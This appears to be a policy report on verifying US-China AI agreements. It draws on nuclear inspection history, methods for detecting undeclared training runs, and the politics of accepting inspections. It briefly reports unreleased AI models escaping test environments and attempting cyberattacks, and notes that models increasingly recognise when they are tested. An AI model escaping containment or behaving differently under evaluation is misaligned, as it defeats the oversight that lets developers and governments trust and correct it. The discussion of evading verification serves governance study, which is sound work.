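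The line between civil and military use is also clearer for uranium than for AI, though not perfectly clear. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, but inspectors can measure how far an operator has enriched the uranium, and power stations do not need weapons-grade fuel. There is no similar measurement for AI, since the same model may help a company write software and an army plan attacks. Even under the nuclear rules, a state may withdraw material from safeguards to power submarines, provided that it informs the IAEA and makes an arrangement with it. A state could use a similar exemption for military computing to hide a prohibited training run.

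Finally, plutonium cannot be copied, so when inspectors recover 8 kilograms that a state had diverted, the state has 8 kilograms less. Finding a copy of a prohibited model might not deprive the state of the model, because there may be a hundred other copies.

### How far to trust the comparison

Baker makes the most detailed case for learning from nuclear verification. The argument takes the main objections that states might raise to AI verification and shows that a nuclear agreement overcame one at least as serious:

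- **Secrecy.** The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. States also let IAEA inspectors work close to secret centrifuge designs, and in 1998 the agency reported that there had been no proven leak of safeguards information since 1970.
- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting large AI data centers would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, which at Epoch AI's typical cost would build a 4-megawatt data center.
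- **Lack of precedent.** Every strong nuclear system began as a weak one. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, then all declared facilities, and only in the 1990s undeclared ones. The superpowers let inspectors count medium-range missiles before they let them count long-range ones.

This optimism depends on researchers first developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on states setting up a limited system that they could strengthen later. Baker considers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips.

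Shih and colleagues also draw on past cooperation, and ask what is possible between the United States and China. They argue that verification could let the two countries make shared safety commitments with more confidence that both are keeping them. Like Baker, they want preparation to start before more capable AI requires more ambitious measures. Their paper is some evidence that Chinese and Western researchers can agree on an approach, though governments may find it harder.

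The best argument against the comparison is that no single nuclear system overcame all these difficulties. The IAEA searches for undeclared sites, but not in the United States or China, the countries that matter most for AI. As recognised nuclear powers, they give the agency a list of facilities it may inspect, and it chooses from that list. American and Soviet inspectors entered each other's bases, but only declared ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes the right to search a great power for hidden sites, though nobody has used it.

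Small violations also mattered less between the superpowers. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so a dozen hidden ones would not have changed the balance, and inspectors only had to catch large-scale cheating. Detection could still be slow. The United States first accused Russia of secretly developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty 26 years after the treaty took effect. Baker concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but only tentatively, because outsiders don't know how soon the United States noticed the missile. In AI, a single hidden training run could be the whole violation, and it might be finished in a month.

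The nuclear record is therefore more useful for designing an inspectorate than for predicting what it would catch. Baker's history also suggests that states accept intrusive inspections only after living with milder ones. Moving from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Additional Protocol took 29 years and a near disaster in Iraq. An AI agreement that initially covered only declared data centers might be the only kind states would sign, but they would have far less time to find and close the gap left by undeclared ones.

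## Checking for training that happened before monitoring

A rival could keep perfect records from the day an agreement began and still have a dangerous model that it trained the year before. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when North Korea and South Africa first declared nuclear programs that had already run for years. The inspectors had to work out what each country had done before they arrived.

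### Complete from what date?

Officials interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series by the US government laboratory PNNL, recall that IAEA staff settled on the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the office of Hans Blix, then head of the agency. The phrase meant that what a state declared was true and that the state had declared everything.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adapts completeness to AI by defining a declaration as complete if the state has no undeclared large computing clusters and has not used its declared clusters for undeclared large-scale work.

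The second condition needs a starting date, because records that begin with monitoring do not cover earlier chip time. To support the claim that the rival has never trained a dangerous model, the declaration would have to list every large training run since the rival first had enough chips. Baker and colleagues describe declarations and checks that repeat at regular intervals, which suits current training. There appears to be no published procedure for verifying what a state trained before its first declaration.

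### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May, North Korea gave the IAEA a first list of its nuclear material and plants. The list included a nearly finished plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium there once, in 1990.

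Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from making it. Plutonium contains several isotopes, atoms of slightly different mass, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore match, but these were, as Blix told the UN Security Council, like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The agency concluded that the plant had probably run several times, but it could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

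North Korea had allowed the sampling voluntarily. Officials interviewed by PNNL believe the country did not know how much the samples would reveal, because the agency had only recently acquired the technology through its work in Iraq.

The inspectors then looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. In September 1992 two officials visited a suspicious building and saw a single storey containing military equipment, but satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures of a second site showed what looked like a waste store being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

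On February 9, 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused. It said the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On April 1, the agency's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and declared that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons.

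In a conference document (United Nations, 1995), North Korea said that solution from an earlier plutonium experiment had gone into the waste tank, and that Blix had demanded the inspection before his staff had begun to redo their calculations. Samples from the two sites might have tested that explanation. Without them, the agency knew that the declaration did not fit the evidence but did not know how much plutonium was missing.

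### South Africa, 1993

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then took them apart in secret. By September 6, 1991, it had melted down all the highly enriched uranium from them. Ten days later its safeguards agreement took effect, and it included the uranium in the stock it declared. The inventory could therefore be complete without showing that any of the uranium had been in a bomb.

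The agency spent months checking that inventory. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "no evidence" that either the inventory or the list of facilities was incomplete. The team had visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert, where it saw a metal building and found no sign of nuclear testing. South Africa had dug two test shafts there before abandoning the site in 1977, when it did not yet have enough uranium for a bomb. The inspectors had seen every place they asked to see without discovering the weapons program. They did have a clue, though. One former official told PNNL that the country had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain, so the agency would eventually have had to raise the matter.

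President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the program on March 24, 1993. Staff had finished destroying most of the secret weapons documents the day before, on an order he had given a week earlier, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The inspectors had to check that South Africa had not produced more bomb material than it had declared.

They could do this because the enrichment plant's operating records had survived. Safeguards rules required the plant to keep records for five years, but it had kept about fifteen years' worth, with electricity data from 1980 onwards. At the inspectors' request, the FBI and agencies in other countries examined samples of the paper and ink, and all confirmed the dates. The inspectors then reconstructed the plant's output with hand calculators, while former staff explained the chemical problems that had reduced it. The inspector in charge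 told PNNL that he made his estimate before he knew the declared figure, and that without this cooperation the team would have had "no chance".

An early calculation did not balance, partly because the plant had kept poor records of its leftover uranium, which it considered almost worthless. Additional records reduced the discrepancy to a size that ordinary measurement errors could explain. After 22 missions, the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. In an account published by SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, a participant calls this kind of accounting complicated but well within the agency's abilities.

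The inspectors and their hosts burned the remaining weapons papers in the desert when they had finished with them. One of the officials admitted to PNNL that copies might exist. A copied bomb design is of limited use to a state without bomb material, and the agency had accounted for the material. A copied AI model file would be a more serious problem, because the file itself is the dangerous object.

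### Looking for the same evidence in AI

Physical evidence exposed the contradiction in North Korea, but the agency needed records and access to determine how large it was. South Africa supplied both because it wanted to be believed. An AI inspector would start with less evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a data center would contain "no physical traces" of prohibited computation.

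Records of past chip purchases are probably the best substitute, since sellers keep their own copies. They could put an upper limit on what a rival might have trained, much as the enrichment plant's capacity limited how much uranium South Africa could have made. A rival that never had more than 1,000 H100s could have performed about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP a year, at the speed assumed earlier, so it could not have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the few years that such chips have existed. But a rival with 100,000 H100s could have completed more than a hundred runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a single year. The limit also fails if the rival smuggled chips or rented them abroad.

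If a rival has many chips, inspectors would need operating logs to rule out a secret training run. Scher proposes that AI developers keep records of their computing jobs, code changes and meetings, and hand over a selection on request. Inspectors could compare these records with the products the company released. He considers this easier to arrange than resident auditors, but weaker as evidence. The evidence is even weaker for the years before the agreement, because the operator controlled the logs and can rewrite them, and digital files have no ink or paper that a laboratory could date to detect the change.

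Logs can leave chip time unexplained even when the operator is honest. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that the operator records as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5×10²⁵. An inspector who calculated the chip time from the recorded figure would be unable to explain a third of the time actually used. If the chips were still being monitored, the inspector could rerun part of the work to find out why, but the code and data for an old run may be gone.

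Saved training records are harder to fake than logs, since a verifier can repeat parts of the training. They can also contain signs of an earlier run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) says a verifier would want to detect when a developer has started from an older model's weights to hide how much computing the new model took. However, the rival would supply records only for the models it admits to having. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every public model to a verified training run, but acknowledges that this would also miss models trained privately or in secret facilities. Shavit's snapshots would tie records to particular chips, but only if the chips had been taking snapshots during the training.

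Logs and training records would be much more convincing if developers had given outsiders hashes of them before anyone had a reason to lie. An outsider who received a file's hash in 2026 could use it in 2028 to check that nobody had altered the file since. This is a good reason to start making the regular disclosures Lifland wants now, even without a treaty, although a developer could still leave a secret run out of them.

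### Interviews and tests for unexplained ability

People may remember a training run after its files are gone, so inspectors could interview them about work done before the restrictions began. The interviews Scher proposes cover only work done since then, and there seems to be no published plan for asking about earlier work.

Iraq's nuclear program shows how much depends on interviewing the right person. For years Iraq mostly sent spokesmen who had learned an official account. Inspectors struggled to understand its centrifuge design until Iraq produced the man who knew it, and he cleared it up in five minutes. One inspector told PNNL that work that took about four years could have taken four months. Another doubted that Iraqis would have spoken freely if interviewed abroad, because their families would have stayed behind. A state hiding a model would have the same reasons to choose who speaks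 to inspectors.

Inspectors could also test the rival's models for abilities that its declared work does not explain. Scher lists this among his 28 measures. If an agreement limits both computing and research, models should stop improving, so a clear improvement would suggest that somebody is breaking the rules. He gives several reasons why such a test could justify an investigation but not prove a violation:

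- The testers need access to the model, so the method fails if the rival develops it entirely in secret.
- Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be from the computing and data that went into it.
- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results less reliable.

Past training is also hard to detect because the method relies on changes in test scores. If a rival made its breakthrough before the first test, there would be no earlier score to compare with.

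Using a model might reveal its existence even without a test. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for economic or military effects too large for the known models to explain, but warn that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to spot. An unused model would have no effects to find, and holding one back would not look unusual, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly do so already.

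### A rival that gives up its chips but keeps the model

Suppose a rival trained a dangerous model in 2027 and joins an agreement in 2028. It puts every chip it owns under monitoring, and inspectors confirm that its declaration of chips is correct and complete. The rival still has a copy of the model on a few storage devices in a safe.

The inspectors would control whether the rival could use a model it had trained before monitoring began. The model needs chips to run, and monitored chips could be limited to a list of approved models, as Scher proposes, if engineers can find a reliable way for a chip to prove which model it is running. The rival also could not train the model much further or run the thousands of copies it might want for research or war. These limits would be valuable to a leader worried mainly about large-scale use.

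This check depends on monitoring nearly all the chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves 16 H100s unmonitored. Together they have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the best openly available models. In about six months, they could also reach the draft's limit on further training of older models. So few chips could serve only a few users, but Baker and colleagues note that a leading model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. They expect sensors and staff reports to be poor at detecting small-scale use, which needs few chips and few people.

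If the rival had already trained a model and hidden its weights, inspectors could not establish that the file existed, count its copies, or stop the rival from giving one to an ally. Scher and Thiergart discuss ways to keep track of every copy of a model, such as keeping the weights in one data center or encrypting them so that only certain chips can read them. These measures have to be in place before anyone makes an unprotected copy, so they could protect the next model but not one the rival had already hidden.

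The rival could also wait to use the model. If the agreement collapsed and the rival got its chips back, it could start using the model at once, while a state that had never trained one would need months to catch up. In the meantime, better chips would make the model easier to run. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime can hold back a fixed level of AI capability indefinitely, and think states should use the time gained to prepare defences.

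## Whether the leader and its rivals would accept checks

Inspectors, power meters, factory counts and training records all need the consent of the state being checked. Satellites and spies don't, but they are poor at finding small hidden sites. A state has reason to accept checks if

benefit of limiting and checking others > cost of limiting itself + cost of being watched

An agreement is possible only if this holds for the leader and the rival at the same time.

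### What the leader stands to gain and lose

Checks help the leader mainly by showing it how much time it has. In *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that a cautious developer may cause a disaster itself if it moves too fast, but if it stops, someone less careful may overtake it. He suggested that it work on making its own AI safe, seek agreements with competitors, and support worldwide monitoring that could stop dangerous projects.

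Information about rivals is useful to the leader even if those rivals accept no limits. Suppose the leader wants to pause for safety work and believes its rival is between 3 and 13 months behind. It can safely pause for only 3 months. If checks showed that the true gap was 8 months, it could pause 5 months longer.

The rival would want to check the leader in return, and might want it to slow down too. Whether the leader would accept that depends largely on how long it expects its lead to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values a lasting victory at 100, a race that nobody decisively wins at 20, and a verified agreement at 60. It should prefer to race if it thinks its chance of lasting victory is above 50 percent. If it also thinks that racing has a one in four chance of ending in a disaster worth nothing to anyone, it should race only if it thinks its chance of lasting victory,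 assuming no disaster, is above 75 percent. A leader might therefore join an agreement because it doubts that its lead will last or because it fears what it is building.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks the United States and China might accept limited monitoring if both expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. But he argues that if a large enough lead would be permanent and decisive, the leader would have no incentive to take part, because warning its rival would weaken its own advantage.

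American policymakers disagree about whether AI systems that build their own successors would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, calls this the main question in the debate over technology controls. People who expect a decisive lead have a strong reason to keep racing, but some of them also think such systems would be dangerous enough to justify limits on the pace of development, provided that China slows down too. Expecting a decisive lead can therefore make a leader either less or more willing to negotiate.

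The leading side also includes both companies and a government, and their positions differ. Companies can open their own data centers to auditors, but only the government can commit the country to a treaty. By early October 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development at the frontier, after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. The US government has not adopted that position. President Trump said in November that he would not allow strong regulations that suppress AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,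 Bessent says* (2026).

### What a rival would want in return

A rival gains from limits that stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but it loses if those limits also keep the rival from catching up. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

Chinese statements support this. The government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct others. Chinese experts may also draw different lessons from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing that after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow took more than a decade to build towards nuclear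 coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The design of the limit determines who benefits from it. A freeze, which requires everyone to stop where they are, preserves the gap between the leader and the rival. A common ceiling closes the gap, because the leader waits at the ceiling while the rival catches up. A rival eight months behind would reach it in about eight months if it kept up its pace. The leader would therefore prefer a freeze and the rival a common ceiling. They might compromise on a ceiling that rises slowly, or the leader might offer something in return for a freeze, such as chips, trade or a share of the benefits of its models.

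Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade with China unless it joins a mutual agreement. They put less weight on pressure in 2025. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1, they called international collaboration the rational American response in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025).

The pressure the United States can apply depends on how much China needs from it. Rhodium Group compared the computing capacity in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, under two American policies. With strict enforcement of chip controls, the United States would have 17 times as much in 2030 if China's own chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grows fast. With looser controls, it would have 5 times as much if Chinese production grows slowly and 3 times as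 much if it grows fast. By 2030, fast Chinese production could cancel most of the effect of strict controls. A rival that expects this has a reason to delay negotiations, and the leader has a reason to seek an agreement before its leverage shrinks.

Pressure also has drawbacks. China could retaliate, for example by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. And a rival that signed only to escape a threat would have more reason to cheat than one that wanted the agreement, so the leader would need stronger verification.

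Some American analysts doubt that China would keep any such promise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety but is not very willing to make robust commitments or abide by them. This is as much a reason to verify an agreement as a reason not to negotiate one, since inspectors are needed when the parties don't trust each other. But if China also refused inspections, its unreliability would be a good reason not to negotiate.

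Chinese scholars have shown more interest in verification than this assessment might suggest. Several helped write the November paper by Shih and colleagues, though the paper does not commit the Chinese government to admitting inspectors.

### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain each other without a treaty. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with attacks on its data centers. To keep the situation stable, the paper recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear beforehand, build data centers away from cities, and give each other some view into those centers.

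Deterrence could make a leader more willing to accept checks. If a rival might attack a data center that it believes is training a superintelligence, the leader benefits from being able to prove that it is not training one. The rival benefits too, because the threat of attack restrains the leader's projects as well as its own, which a freeze does not do.

But a state cannot deter a project it doesn't know about. Open research suggests that satellites and electricity records could miss a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the threat would work mainly against large, visible projects. It is also hard to know when to act, because a training run that leads to a dangerous model looks like any other from outside. A state may start a war over an ordinary product if it acts too early, but if it waits too long, destroying the chips won't destroy copies of the model. Better verification would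 reduce some of these problems, so deterrence is a poor substitute for it.

### Access that reassures can also endanger

Even a compliant state may refuse inspection, because of the transparency-security tradeoff that Harack and colleagues describe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this tradeoff rules out an agreement when any inspection thorough enough to show that a state is complying would also reveal enough to help an enemy attack it later. They found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

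The difficulty of verification varies with the technology, as Daley illustrates with a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian buildings, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines one may also learn commercial secrets.

A large AI data center shares features of both. Like a silo, it is a large fixed installation that needs a lot of power. But the same chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal how fast a state can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organizes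 its most valuable work.

The leader and the rival also risk different things by accepting checks. Most of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's survey are in the United States, so Washington would reveal little by declaring their locations, while China would reveal more. But the leader has more to lose if inspectors learn how it trains its models, because the rival could use that knowledge to catch up. The two sides might therefore agree more easily to declare sites than to let inspectors examine training records.

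### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording, but the number of inspections mattered because every visit was also an opportunity to spy.

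Daley regards each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from the science. The value of the visits also depended heavily on other evidence. Suppose one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year is a bomb test, and inspectors choose where to go at random. Three visits would find the test 6 percent of the time, and seven would find it 14 percent of the time. If better seismometers reduced the suspicious tremors to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 percent. Spending money on seismometers might therefore have helped the ban more than arguing over four extra visits.

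The talks produced only a partial ban. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover only data centers large enough to see from space.

Technical uncertainty also gave opponents of the test ban an argument. A state could muffle the seismic signal of an underground test, but how well this would hide the test depended on geology, construction and any other evidence the test left. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and demanded certainty, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to use and what would happen to a state caught using it. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects the same argument over any compute threshold. Someone will have to decide how large a hidden training run the parties must be able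 to detect, how soon, and with what probability. Opponents can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is worthless.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

It seems natural to expect better technology to solve this problem by letting verifiers learn more with less intrusion. Daley argues that it can also make the problem worse, through a cycle with four steps:

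1. A state fears that monitoring data will expose its secrets, so it agrees to provide less.
2. With less data, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

AI speeds up the cycle because software that is better at recognising a prohibited run is also better at extracting other information from the same data. Suppose a verifier needs hourly power readings to detect prohibited training, and the host could provide readings as often as every ten minutes without revealing its experiment schedule. The two sides can agree on hourly readings. New software might then detect prohibited training from daily readings. But if it can also work out the host's schedule from readings taken more than once a week, no interval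 is acceptable to both sides, even though the verifier needs less data than before.

The host also has to consider that a set of readings that is safe to hand over today may not be safe in five years, when the other side can analyse its stored copy with a much better model.

The parties could design the monitoring to reveal little except compliance, a property Daley calls filterability. The host must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, and the parties would test how much they could infer by combining many separate results. On-site confidentiality measures serve the same purpose. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he thinks no one has shown that a whole agreement could be made safe against a state. Such monitoring also could not control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

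Cryptographic proofs are the best counterexample to Daley's argument. As he accepts, a well-designed zero-knowledge protocol can, under stated assumptions, limit what the proof itself reveals, so better analysis of the proof should not uncover much more. For now, this counterexample applies mainly to inference, because proving a large training run still takes far too much computation.

The parties could also settle the standard of proof before an agreement is within reach. Daley proposes joint tests with agreed assumptions about the cheater, disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trust could keep sensitive methods secret. With such tests, opponents would have to dispute the results instead of inventing a new objection each time. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas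 that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI researchers would need much shorter rounds of testing, but they could start unofficially before governments negotiate.

The cycle Daley describes could happen, but he doesn't show that it must. The United States and the Soviet Union moved in the opposite direction on nuclear weapons. They relied on satellites alone in 1972 but let inspectors into each other's missile bases after 1987. Access became easier to accept as relations improved and inspectors gained experience. The cycle seems most likely if AI advances quickly while relations are bad, and an AI agreement would probably have to be made under those conditions.

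### Five political arrangements

The table compares five forms that checks on a rival could take. A multilateral agency could also administer any of the three agreements listed above it in the table.

| Arrangement | Who must consent | What the leader gives up | What follows a detected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and export controls | The leader and the countries that supply or resell chips | Sales to the rival | Trade blacklists and tighter controls |
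| Mutual warning of large runs | The United States, China and other countries hosting relevant chips | Secrecy about its large runs | More inspections or loss of market access |
| Negotiated slowdown | The same governments, able to bind their companies | Speed, and probably part of its lead | The other side may speed up again |
| Treaty halt | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | All new training above the limit | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force |
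| Multilateral agency | All its members | Control over who inspects it and what they conclude | A report to a political body |

**Intelligence and export controls** are the only arrangement already in operation. They require neither the rival's agreement nor any disclosure by the leader. Three days before the Shenzhen summit in November, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain advanced chips or rent them abroad. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, and six other Southeast Asian entities, Rhodium Group reports. These measures can slow a rival, but they also give it a strong incentive to make its own chips and don't encourage it to cooperate with inspectors. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it is allowed to buy because it is building its own chip industry, though he thinks it is many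 years behind.

Daley analyses **mutual warning**, an arrangement in which each state would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Failing to declare one would be a violation. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody can alter undetected. A secretariat run by both sides would compare selected records with chip inventories, and could ask for managed access if they didn't match. Neither side would have to stop training, so this is the easiest agreement for a leader to accept. It also provides the least safety, since a state could declare a dangerous run and carry it out. Detecting an undeclared run would give warning only if it happened before the run ended.

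**A negotiated slowdown** requires more of both sides. AI 2040's Plan A begins with the inference-only plan and later allows supervised training. The later stage would let the rival keep improving its models, which a permanent freeze would not. The leader gets assurance that nobody is racing while it moves carefully. If one side catches the other cheating, the obvious response is to resume full-speed development. That threat is credible, but carrying it out would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent, so a government might overlook a small violation.

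**A treaty halt** such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted demands the most from the leader, which could not even repeat the training runs behind its current models. But a ban on new training alone would leave the leader with its existing models, so a rival could see the halt as keeping it in second place. To accept, the rival would have to fear superintelligence more than it resents being behind.

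The draft's penalties are much harsher than those of most arms control treaties. States would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions. If nothing else worked and there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, states could sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy the data center. The penalties apply to countries that never joined as well as to members, because a halt fails if one country stays outside and carries on. But states would need to be confident in the evidence, since a false alarm could lead to an attack on a country that had kept the rules.

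**A multilateral agency** could make inspections easier to accept, because the host would be admitting international staff instead of its rival's officials. It would also give other countries a say. But the agency could do little about a violation by a great power. The IAEA's board reports breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can both veto a response. An AI agency set up the same way could publish evidence against either country, but the other would have to decide how to respond. A host would also have more reason to worry about leaks as more members received the agency's findings.

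### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but no agreement they have announced limits training or allows inspections. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. A commentary in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the May meeting with promoting a relationship of "strategic stability" and a more pragmatic approach to AI.

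In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also describes it as an exchange of views. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

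Trade officials have had a large part in these talks. The first AI dialogue took place within the eighth round of US-China trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This could help negotiators link AI limits to trade, as Goldstein and Salib want, but it could also let disputes about tariffs and chips hold up progress on AI safety. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), a consultant told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust.

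*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the next dialogue would include sharing methods of testing AI and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

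Bessent said the two presidents agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump also said they wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The military promise would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell from a data center or a weapon whether a person approved an order. The alert channel is closer to what Daley has in mind, but it covers incidents after they happen, while his agreement would require notice before a training run begins.

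The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments could use the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Agreed definitions would also help verification, since inspectors cannot check a limit until the parties say what it covers. Trump and Xi should have another opportunity to discuss AI in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce runs until January 10, 2027, so trade will probably take up much of the meeting.

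Other governments are trying to widen the discussion. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover disclosure of risks and incidents and include independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027, which would bring the United States and China into the same talks. Neither proposal yet specifies who would inspect whom.

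Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call therefore lacks the governments that matter most. Two of the companies at the frontier have accepted some outside scrutiny in principle, but the agreement does not give anyone access to data centers in China.
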